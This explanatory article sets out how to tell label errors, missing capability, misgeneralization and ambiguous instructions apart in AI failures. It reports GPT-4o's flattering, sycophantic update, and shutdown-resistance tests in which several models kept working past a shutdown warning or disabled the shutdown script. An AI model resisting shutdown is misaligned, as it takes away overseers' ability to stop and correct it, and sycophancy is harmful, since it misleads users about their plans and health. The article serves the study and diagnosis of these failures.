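# Telling label noise, missing capability and misgeneralization apart in AI model failures

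## What could explain a model's failure, and what each explanation predicts

When an AI model gives a bad answer, the cause may be the data its developers used, the limits of what the model can do, the rule it learned, or the test that marked the answer as bad. Most discussions focus on three causes. The first is wrong labels, where a label is the answer, preference or reward that someone attaches to an example to train or grade a model. The second is missing capability, which means the model cannot do the task even after reasonable attempts to bring the ability out. The third is misgeneralization, which means the model behaves competently in new situations but follows a learned rule other than the intended one. These causes need very different fixes, so a wrong diagnosis wastes effort and can make the problem worse.

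All three explanations could account for one well-documented failure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The chatbot became markedly sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, users reported that it praised a business idea for literal excrement on a stick and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

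Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a very large body of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual post-training steps. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by people or by other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

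On that account, the labels are wrong. A user who clicks thumbs-up on undeserved praise gives a bad answer a high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains the mechanism in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare responses and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. If people favour responses that match the user's premise, the reward model can learn to reward agreement, and training on that reward can strengthen the model's tendency to agree.

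The model may also have given the same praise because it could not tell a hopeless business plan from a promising one. Researchers who study sycophancy guard against this by first checking what the model knows. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analyses only cases where the model gives the right answer to a neutrally worded question. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. When a simulated user then objected, OLMo 3, an open model, abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and 32% of the time afterwards. Missing knowledge cannot explain that rise. A business plan has no answer key, so the equivalent check would be to ask the model about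 the same plan in neutral words and present it as a stranger's.

A model can misgeneralize even when its labels are correct. If most users in the training data had sound plans and raters rightly preferred encouraging replies, a model could learn "encourage the user" where its developers meant "encourage the user if the plan is sound". Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They graded responses in three datasets of human preferences and measured how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user's claim was valid. A model trained on such data can learn to associate agreement with reward in general, even if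 raters had good reasons to prefer the agreeable responses. Wrong labels remain a possible explanation too. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by users of a public website, but slightly negative in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries, so the right diagnosis may depend on which dataset a model learned from.

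### Inability and the wrong rule

"Cannot do the task" needs a working definition, because a model can have an ability that it does not show. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or a similar technique can get it to perform the task. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, adopt a similar definition and call it provisional. This definition does not sharply separate abilities a model already has from those it lacks, since enough fine-tuning will teach a new skill as well as uncover an old one.

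Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between inability and a wrong rule with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside an expert bot it could follow. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the bot and incurred repeated penalties. Its training rewards had all been correct. When the learned rule amounts to a goal, as "follow the partner" does here, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization.

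Both changes are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it now encounters. The distinction affects how to repair the model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of how the world works and what earns reward. Improving the world model should reduce blundering, but if the reward model is biased, it can also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

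### Random and systematic label errors

Random label noise consists of errors with no pattern the model could learn. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on a fraction R of cases, and each label independently flips with probability η. The rule disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label intact, or if the rule is right and the label flipped, so the total rate of disagreement is R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R. As long as η is below one half, this rate grows with R, so the noise doesn't change how the rules rank. With a fifth of the labels flipped, a rule with 10% true error disagrees with 26% of the labels, and one with 30% true error disagrees with 38%. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why a learner can therefore still find a good rule by picking the one that best fits the noisy labels. The learner does need a larger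 sample than it would with clean labels.

Systematic label error follows a pattern, so a wrong rule can fit the labels better than the intended one. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans in a training set are flawed and raters prefer praise for every one of them. The intended rule, to praise sound plans and criticize flawed ones, now conflicts with a fifth of the labels, while "praise everything" fits them all. The share of wrong labels is the same as before, but collecting more data of this kind only makes the wrong rule more certain to fit best.

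Real labels usually contain a mixture of random and systematic error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a measurement, made up of the item's true value plus separate errors from the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and passing circumstances. An annotator without medical knowledge may consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. A tired annotator may mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true in one session and false in the next. Passing slips like this behave much like random noise, while stable tendencies become systematic error when many annotators share them or when one annotator labels most items of a certain kind.

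Hiring more raters helps with independent errors, which tend to cancel out around a stable judgement. It doesn't remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if the raters never influence one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions might cause such a shift in what raters prefer, though this is a hypothesis. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation error can distort conclusions even when raters agree closely.

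A wrong label in the training data changes the model, while one in the test's answer key changes only the score, by marking a correct answer as a failure or a wrong one as a success. Counting all agreement with the user as sycophancy is this kind of scoring error, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues first judge whether the user's claim is valid. The worst case is the same error in both places. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward and also among the measures in its trial of the update on a small group of users. The trial looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though a few expert testers had remarked that the model felt slightly off.

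### Coverage gaps and ambiguous instructions

Two further causes do not fit the three-way division well. One is a coverage gap, where the training data lacks some kind of situation, though every label present is correct. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where apples earned reward, monsters did damage and shields gave protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, with almost no time without monsters. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had met stretches without monsters, and it did almost as well as one trained on the full 200. Both diagnoses apply to the first agent's failure, because it misgeneralized from data that had a coverage gap. A gap can also leave a model unable to act competently, as happened to the agent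 with the upside-down view.

When instructions are ambiguous, a model that reads them sensibly can seem to have a bad goal. In a test environment built by Palisade Research, several models kept working on their tasks when they should have allowed a shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time under one clarified instruction, and 2% of the time when told to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Ambiguity probably explains most of the behaviour in this environment, but it is harder to say whether it explains the remaining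 2%.

A failure can also have several causes at once. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that flawed outcomes often build up from decisions at several stages of development. A sycophantic reply, for example, could result partly from biased clicks, partly from an overly broad rule and partly from a user profile in the prompt. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any change to the models' training.

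### Predictions that separate the causes

An intervention should have different results depending on what caused the failure. The table gives the expected results of five interventions, assuming each failure has a single cause. "Sampling again" means asking the model the same question many times with randomness in its answers turned on. The "suspect data" are the training examples that an investigator believes caused the failure.

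| Cause | Correct the test | Sample again | Change the situation | Fine-tune on a few correct examples | Remove suspect data and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-key error | Failure disappears | Same "wrong" answer returns | Failure follows the faulty test items | No real failure to repair | No change |
| Random label noise in training | Failure remains | Answers vary, often with the right one among them | Errors appear everywhere, without a pattern | Some improvement | Modest improvement across the board |
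| Systematic label error in training | Failure remains, or shows up for the first time | Same error returns | Failure appears wherever the labelling pattern applies, familiar cases included | Rapid improvement | Failure shrinks |
| Capability limit | Failure remains | Right answer is very rare | Failure follows difficulty | Little improvement on new cases | No change |
| Misgeneralization | Failure remains | Same competent but unwanted behaviour returns | Familiar cases go well; failure appears where the learned and intended rules differ | Rapid improvement | Little change; adding cases that separate the rules helps |
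| Coverage gap | Failure remains | Hard to predict | Failure is confined to the missing kind of situation | Rapid improvement, if the examples come from the gap | No change; adding the missing cases helps |
| Ambiguous instructions | Failure disappears with clearer wording | Answers may split between readings | Failure follows the wording | Model settles on one reading | No change |

These entries are hypotheses, and some have more experimental support than others. No single column is enough to settle a diagnosis. Fine-tuning should distinguish capability limits from most of the other explanations, but it does little to show whether a model learned a wrong rule from bad labels or generalized badly from good ones. Behaviour in familiar situations is better evidence for that distinction, because systematic label error should already cause failures there and misgeneralization should not. An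 investigator can detect those failures only with a test that does not repeat the raters' mistake.

The Codex paper shows how hard it can be to tell misgeneralization from missing capability. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained clean code, and an instruction to write correct code closed only a little of the gap. Since the model could evidently do better, the researchers concluded that it was matching the quality of its prompt instead of serving the user. The main objection, which they also raised, is that unusual input might impair a model, so that it could not have written good code after such a prompt. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because ordinary public code is full of similar bugs. Their argument from the training data is reasonable, though a direct test would be stronger.

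### Why a cause is a counterfactual claim

Each diagnosis is a counterfactual claim. Blaming wrong labels, for example, means claiming that the model would not have failed if the labels had been correct and everything else had stayed the same. The philosopher David Lewis based an influential theory of causation on conditionals of this form in 1973, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) records that decades of debate have cast doubt on any simple version. One difficulty is that a model's failure can have two causes that are each sufficient. If biased clicks and a user profile would each have been enough to produce the flattery, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a simple test would wrongly rule out both. Investigators then have to remove the candidates together as well as one at a time.

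Reading a transcript of a failure is not enough to distinguish what caused it from what merely occurred alongside it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) therefore criticizes the common practice of having a person or a model read finished transcripts and assign each a category of failure. One of the classification schemes it discusses reports that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs.

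Actual interventions can still change too much at once. When OpenAI withdrew its April update, the assistant became more balanced again, which is good evidence that the update was responsible. But the withdrawal undid every change together, so it could not show which of them mattered. Blank and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the labels. They trained OLMo 3 on pairs in which a large model had written every preferred response and a much smaller one every rejected response, and OLMo 3 then gave in to the user 35% of the time. When they trained it on the same texts with the preferences reversed, it gave in 0.6% of the time. The labels made the difference, although reversing them also taught the model to favour the weaker writer in every other respect.

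*CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in which investigators, where feasible, replay the failed case and vary the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If that does not isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", so that nobody retrains the model to work around a broken tool.

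## Checking the test for wrong answers and ambiguous instructions

An investigator should check that a model actually failed before asking why. Most other diagnostic tests rely on the grade being correct, so a grading mistake carries over into the diagnosis. If developers train the model to match an incorrect answer key, they also teach it to replace a correct answer with a false one.

Rechecking every item in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, usually costs too much, so auditors start by flagging the items where strong models disagree with the answer key. People then review those items, fix any wrong answers in the key, and drop items that have no clear answer. A strong model's disagreement is some evidence against the key, and the better the model, the stronger the evidence. This method can't catch a wrong answer in the key if all the models happen to give the same one.

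### Older benchmarks

The best-known early audit is by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio, then showed flagged examples to five paid online workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers endorsed it. About half of the flagged labels were errors by this standard, and the estimated error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten datasets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of sketches.

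Those figures are lower bounds, since the workers saw only flagged examples. They confirmed errors in about 6% of the 50,000 test images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Experts then examined a sample that included unflagged images more slowly, and judged 16% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled, which puts the total nearer 20%. However, more than half of those extra errors were ambiguous pictures that fitted two labels equally well.

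Even a few wrong answers in a test's answer key can account for most of a good model's recorded failures. Suppose a model scores 95% on a test where the key is wrong for 3.3% of the items, and that it answered all of those items correctly. Then 3.3 of the 5 points it lost were for correct answers, or about two thirds of its recorded failures. For a model that scores 60% on the same test, the share is only 3.3 points out of 40, or 8%, so audits matter most when models score well.

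The two-thirds figure assumes that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If it gives that answer on half of the mislabeled items, 1.65% of the test consists of false failures and another 1.65% of false successes. These cancel out, so the score of 95% is correct, but a third of the failures on the investigator's list are spurious and some real ones are missing from it.

Models do repeat annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking. But on just the 1,428 images where reviewers had agreed on a different label, a large network called NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal was inevitable, because a model that matches a wrong label cannot also match the right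 one. The researchers had also used a close relative of ResNet-18 to propose the corrections, which may have favoured ResNet-18. Even so, to rank first by the original labels, NASNet must have predicted the annotators' mistakes on images it had not trained on, which it could not have done if the mistakes were random.

By 2025, some developers had stopped reporting scores on older language benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Leading models scored around 95%, and many people assumed the remaining errors were mostly noise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on fifteen benchmarks. They gave the questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They dropped 662 of the 3,662 questions, leaving 3,000 for what they call "platinum" benchmarks,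 on which a perfect score should be possible.

Most of the faults were in the questions. Vendrow and colleagues dropped 310 questions and corrected the answers to only 26, not counting the one visual benchmark, where they had to redo all the labels. One maths problem mentioned ten cattle stalls and later twenty. A reading test asked, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", apparently because a worker had changed "is" to "isn't" to make an ordinary question unanswerable.

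On most of the benchmarks, noise of this kind accounted for more than half of the models' recorded failures. The rest were real, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model got everything right. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The noise had obscured this error, which is regular enough to be a good lead for an investigator. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may no longer make this mistake.

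### Recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks use harder problems and more expert reviewers, but they still contain many errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

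The benchmark changed between 2024 and 2026, so the two error rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that the human reviewers probably missed many errors that stronger models later helped to find. In 2024 the best models solved under 2% of the problems, so they produced few correct answers that could have exposed a wrong answer key. After the corrections, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported higher scores across the board and similar rankings. A benchmark with errors can therefore be good enough for comparing models but misleading about what any one of them can't do.

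Programming benchmarks usually grade a model by running tests on its code, so a faulty test has the same effect as a wrong answer key. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real problems in open-source software. Three engineers had vetted each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

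About a third of the audited problems had tests that required details the task never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix failed if the programmer chose another name. Nearly a fifth had tests for features that the description left out. The flawed problems amount to about 82 of the 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which seems to leave very few real failures.

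Some of the successes were also false. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce original fixes or specific wording from some of the problems. An audit that reviews only failures will miss cases like these, and its corrections can only raise scores. Auditors should therefore also check a random sample of the answers that the test marked correct.

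OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. This audit did look for both tests that reject correct fixes and tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 34.1% of the 731 public tasks broken. AI agents working with a researcher put the figure at 27.4%. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed a fair number of the broken ones.

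### Ambiguous instructions and the shutdown case

A task that leaves out a requirement can make a capable programmer look incompetent. Unclear priorities may have had a similar effect in the shutdown tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it reached later problems anyway. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

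Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda built a similar environment and varied the instructions. They used a stricter measure, counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately after the warning. Saving its work or looking through the files first counted as non-compliance, so the low figure in the table's first row doesn't mean the model usually sabotaged the shutdown. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

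| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also had no failures in 500 runs each. Across those 1,000 runs, that makes a true failure rate above about 0.3% unlikely, though only for this environment and these prompts. A drive to survive should have shown up most clearly when the model faced replacement, but it did not.

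But the clarified prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes responded to the warning by doing nothing, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining how to comply. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite being told in advance that it must, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In the discussion of the Google DeepMind post, one of the post's authors compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game might assume that getting around the rule is the puzzle.

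Palisade ran a follow-up with clearer instructions, and resistance fell but did not disappear in every model. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes models that resist being turned off so that they can keep pursuing their goals, which is roughly the motive DeepMind found. But Palisade stresses that some models disabled the shutdown script even when explicitly told not to, and suspects that current training makes models push too hard to complete tasks. It also grants that experiments like these mostly show that a behaviour can occur, and reveal less about when or why.

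The diagnosis of "ambiguous instructions" is still disputed. One critic in the same discussion pointed out that the original warning was fairly clear, since a student told to hand over their pen if asked during a quiz would not normally hide it. Another argued that the models had inferred that shutdown would stop them from finishing, and that a more forceful instruction outweighed this reasoning. On that view, the clearer prompt suppresses the behaviour in one setting, but the same reasoning could still lead to other unwanted actions that no prompt has ruled out.

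This objection is fair, because stopping a behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal its cause. An emphatic order could clear up confusion, or it could override an inclination the model already had. Nanda replied that the difference matters less if developers can reliably set priorities in plain language, since a model that takes its goals from its instructions is much easier to control than one with fixed goals of its own. That may be right about how serious the problem is, but it doesn't identify the cause. The most informative runs for finding the cause are those where the instruction was clear but not emphatic, and their results vary between models and wordings, which makes this environment a poor place to look for a survival drive.

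Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by removing the ambiguity before they run the test. For *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) wrote 175 short questions meant to have only one reasonable reading, on matters where a model was unlikely to be indifferent between the answers. Models could reply that a question was unclear. The researchers asked each question 20 times and counted how many incompatible positions a model took. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, so at least some of the inconsistency that other studies report in such models may come from how those studies worded their questions.

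## What errors in training labels do to a model

Once an audit has confirmed that a failure is real, an investigator may suspect the training labels. The share of labels that are wrong is a poor guide to the damage they do. A model can learn a task perfectly even when a fifth of its labels are wrong, while errors in barely 1% of labels can make another model fail on every case of a certain kind.

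### Why 20% can be harmless and 1.2% harmful

Suppose a filter sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam", and each training label has a 20% chance of flipping to the other class. Fake parcel notices are all spam, so about 80% of them are labeled "spam" and 20% "not spam". An ideal learner, meaning one that gives each kind of message its most common label, correctly classifies them all as spam. The earlier formula for random noise implies that this holds at any flipping rate below one half.

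With more than two classes, a learner can tolerate even more noise, because the correct label only has to be the most common one. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) cites a 2017 finding that neural networks can perform well with 100 random labels for every original one. With ten classes, the correct class would get about 11 of every 101 labels, and each of the others would get about 10.

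Now suppose there is no random noise, but 2% of the messages are genuine invoices from small foreign firms, and annotators wrongly marked 60% of these as spam. Only 1.2% of all labels are wrong, but the ideal learner follows the majority label and blocks all these invoices. It is wrong on 2% of messages, which is worse than the annotators. If the annotators had mislabelled 40% of the invoices, the learner would have made no mistakes.

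A model can learn the annotators' mistake about foreign invoices only if it can tell those invoices from others. A crude filter that treats all invoices alike would be trained on mostly correct labels and would let the foreign ones through. A better model might learn what the foreign invoices have in common, and so learn the mistake. Systematic error can therefore do more harm to a more capable model.

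The reassuring result for random noise depends on having many labels for each kind of case. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the majority vote of eleven labels is wrong about 1% of the time, the majority vote of three about 10%, and a single label 20%. Random noise therefore harms performance most on rare cases, where an investigator could easily mistake its effects for a coverage gap.

The result also assumes that the model learns general patterns and doesn't memorize individual examples. A model that memorizes will reproduce the wrong labels and may apply them to similar new cases. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports such a difference between two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Llama fitted wrong answers nearly as fast as correct ones, and tolerated fewer of them than Qwen did on maths and science.

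### Confident learning

Investigators rarely have time to reread a whole training set, so they need a way to pick out suspect labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used four-step method for doing this. The same method flagged the suspect labels in the audit of ten test sets.

1. **Predict each label with a model that hasn't seen it.** Split the data into four parts, train on three of them, predict the fourth, and rotate. Otherwise the model might simply have memorized the labels.
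2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for "dog" is the average probability that the model gives to "dog" across all the images with that label. If the model is overconfident about dogs, the threshold rises to match.
3. **Tabulate given labels against likely true ones.** For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of these as the likely true label. An image that reaches no threshold stays out of the table. Scaling each row up to the full number of images with that label gives an estimate of how many errors of each type the dataset contains.
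4. **Rank the suspects.** Take the probability of the given label and subtract the highest probability among the other classes. The most negative results are the most suspicious.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". A photo labeled "fox" gets a probability of 0.1 for fox and 0.9 for dog, so it enters the table as a likely dog, with a margin of −0.8. Another photo labeled "fox" gets 0.3 and 0.7. The model's best guess is still dog, but 0.7 is below the dog threshold, so this photo stays out of the table. On ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labeled as a broader class, "projectile".

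Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find all the wrong labels and no others if the model's probabilities are good enough and the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class. The foreign invoices break the second condition. The ideal learner gives each of them a 60% probability of being spam. Since all the other labels are correct, both thresholds are close to 100%, so none of the invoices enters the table. If the investigator skips the table and ranks every message by its margin, the invoices with correct labels will look the most suspicious because their labels disagree with the model, and deleting them would make the problem worse.

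Hard and rare examples cause false alarms for a similar reason. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) points out that models tend to have low confidence in both hard and mislabelled examples and to learn both late in training. For example, if a model has seen few hairless dogs, a correct label on one looks like a mistake. A filter that deletes such examples removes the data the model most needs. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) gives less weight in training to examples whose labels the model assigns low probability, so that it doesn't fit the errors. This improved detection in nearly all the paper's experiments, but they used artificially corrupted data, and the method would also give less weight to correct labels on hard examples. A person should review the flagged examples before deleting any.

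### Detection by language models

Chong and colleagues used a simpler method. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on a labelled dataset, then ranked held-out examples by how improbable their labels were under the model. This beat earlier methods by 9 to 36 percentage points on a standard measure that combines precision and recall, and adding confident learning made little difference. Pretraining probably helps because it gives the model knowledge that doesn't come from the annotators. For example, a model pretrained on a lot of film criticism is likely to assign a low probability to the label "positive" on a scathing review. These results are from 2022. Current models are far stronger and can also assess labels without training on the dataset, which avoids learning its errors, although they may share some of the annotators' biases.

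Chong and colleagues corrupted up to 20% of the part-of-speech labels in a collection of tweets. When they changed labels at random, the model's true accuracy stayed high. When they used mistakes that human annotators had made, true accuracy fell steadily as they added more, while accuracy measured against equally flawed test labels appeared to rise. The human mistakes were also harder to find than the random ones, because the model gave many of them about the same probability as correct labels, so a ranking by probability would miss them.

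### Preference labels

A preference label records which of two responses is better, so an error swaps the pair. If swaps are random and happen at a known rate ε, developers can correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the pair as labelled − ε × loss on the pair swapped] / (1 − 2ε)

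When the error rate ε is 20%, the pair as labelled gets a weight of 4/3 and the swapped pair gets −1/3. These weights cancel the effect of the errors on average. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. The formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to be wrong, so it can't remove a consistent preference for flattery among labellers.

Several recent experiments deliberately swap the preferred and rejected responses in some training pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of pairs and found that its own correction method beat the alternatives at every rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a swap depend on the pair, and the performance of ordinary DPO dropped rapidly as swaps became more common. The performance of methods designed for random noise dropped somewhat less. The measured effect of noise can also depend on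 the metric. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), added noise slightly improved one model's accuracy at predicting held-out preferences, but its responses won fewer comparisons.

Patterned errors can do more or less harm than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used a method that tries to filter out random errors to train simulated robots on preferences between pairs of movements. On a running task with 40% of preferences wrong, the robot scored 309 on average when the errors were random, but only 2 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model found hardest to separate. On a walking task, the robot scored 120 when the errors were random and 360 when they fell mainly on similar movements. Scores varied a lot between runs, so these figures are uncertain.

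Li and colleagues also had a small vision-language model choose between images of a pole balancing on a cart. It chose wrongly 46% of the time, but the training still worked fairly well, with a score of −201. With random errors at the same rate, the score was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm. The damage from a patterned error therefore depends on whether it rewards a behaviour that a model can learn.

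### Rewards from automatic checkers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program or another model checks each answer and gives a reward if it passes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that if the checker's errors are random, learning depends on the share of right answers it rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. If it rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the difference is 70% minus 20%, or 50 percentage points, and the model still improves, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If the difference is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse.

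Experimental results differ on how much error is tolerable. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a Qwen model to write short programs and inverted all the test results for a random share of the problems, choosing a new share on each pass through the problems. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model on maths problems after replacing correct answers with wrong ones that the untrained model had produced. They also trained five models on 600 questions about databases, once with the human annotators' errors and once with corrected answers.

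| Experiment | Error | Share wrong | Result compared with correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random, new each time | 20% | Less than 1 point lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | Random, new each time | 30% | 2 points lower |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | The model's most common wrong answer | 30% | Similar in most settings |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | The model's most common wrong answer | 70% | Qwen still improves on maths and science |
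| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers | 10% | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers | 100% | 9.8 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Human mistakes | 62% | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |

At low error rates, the results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues' confidence interval for 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so their data are compatible with a loss like the one Zhu and Kang found at 10%. The papers also differ in the kind of error they study. Random errors that are new each time tend to average out, but a wrong answer in the key is still there when the model returns to the problem. Zhu and Kang tried a correction designed for random noise, and it didn't help even when they supplied the true error rate. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) attribute most of the conflict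 to this difference in the kind of error.

That explanation doesn't cover the Qwen results at 70%, which also come from the model's own wrong answers. Part of the reason may be that stated error rates are too high. When Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in a dataset from earlier research, 16.4% were correct.

The popularity of Qwen models in this research also makes the results harder to interpret. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen maths model's score on a common test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. When researchers showed the Qwen model the first 60% of each test problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, so it had probably seen the test in pretraining. High tolerance of label errors on that test may therefore reflect what the model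 already knew more than how it learns.

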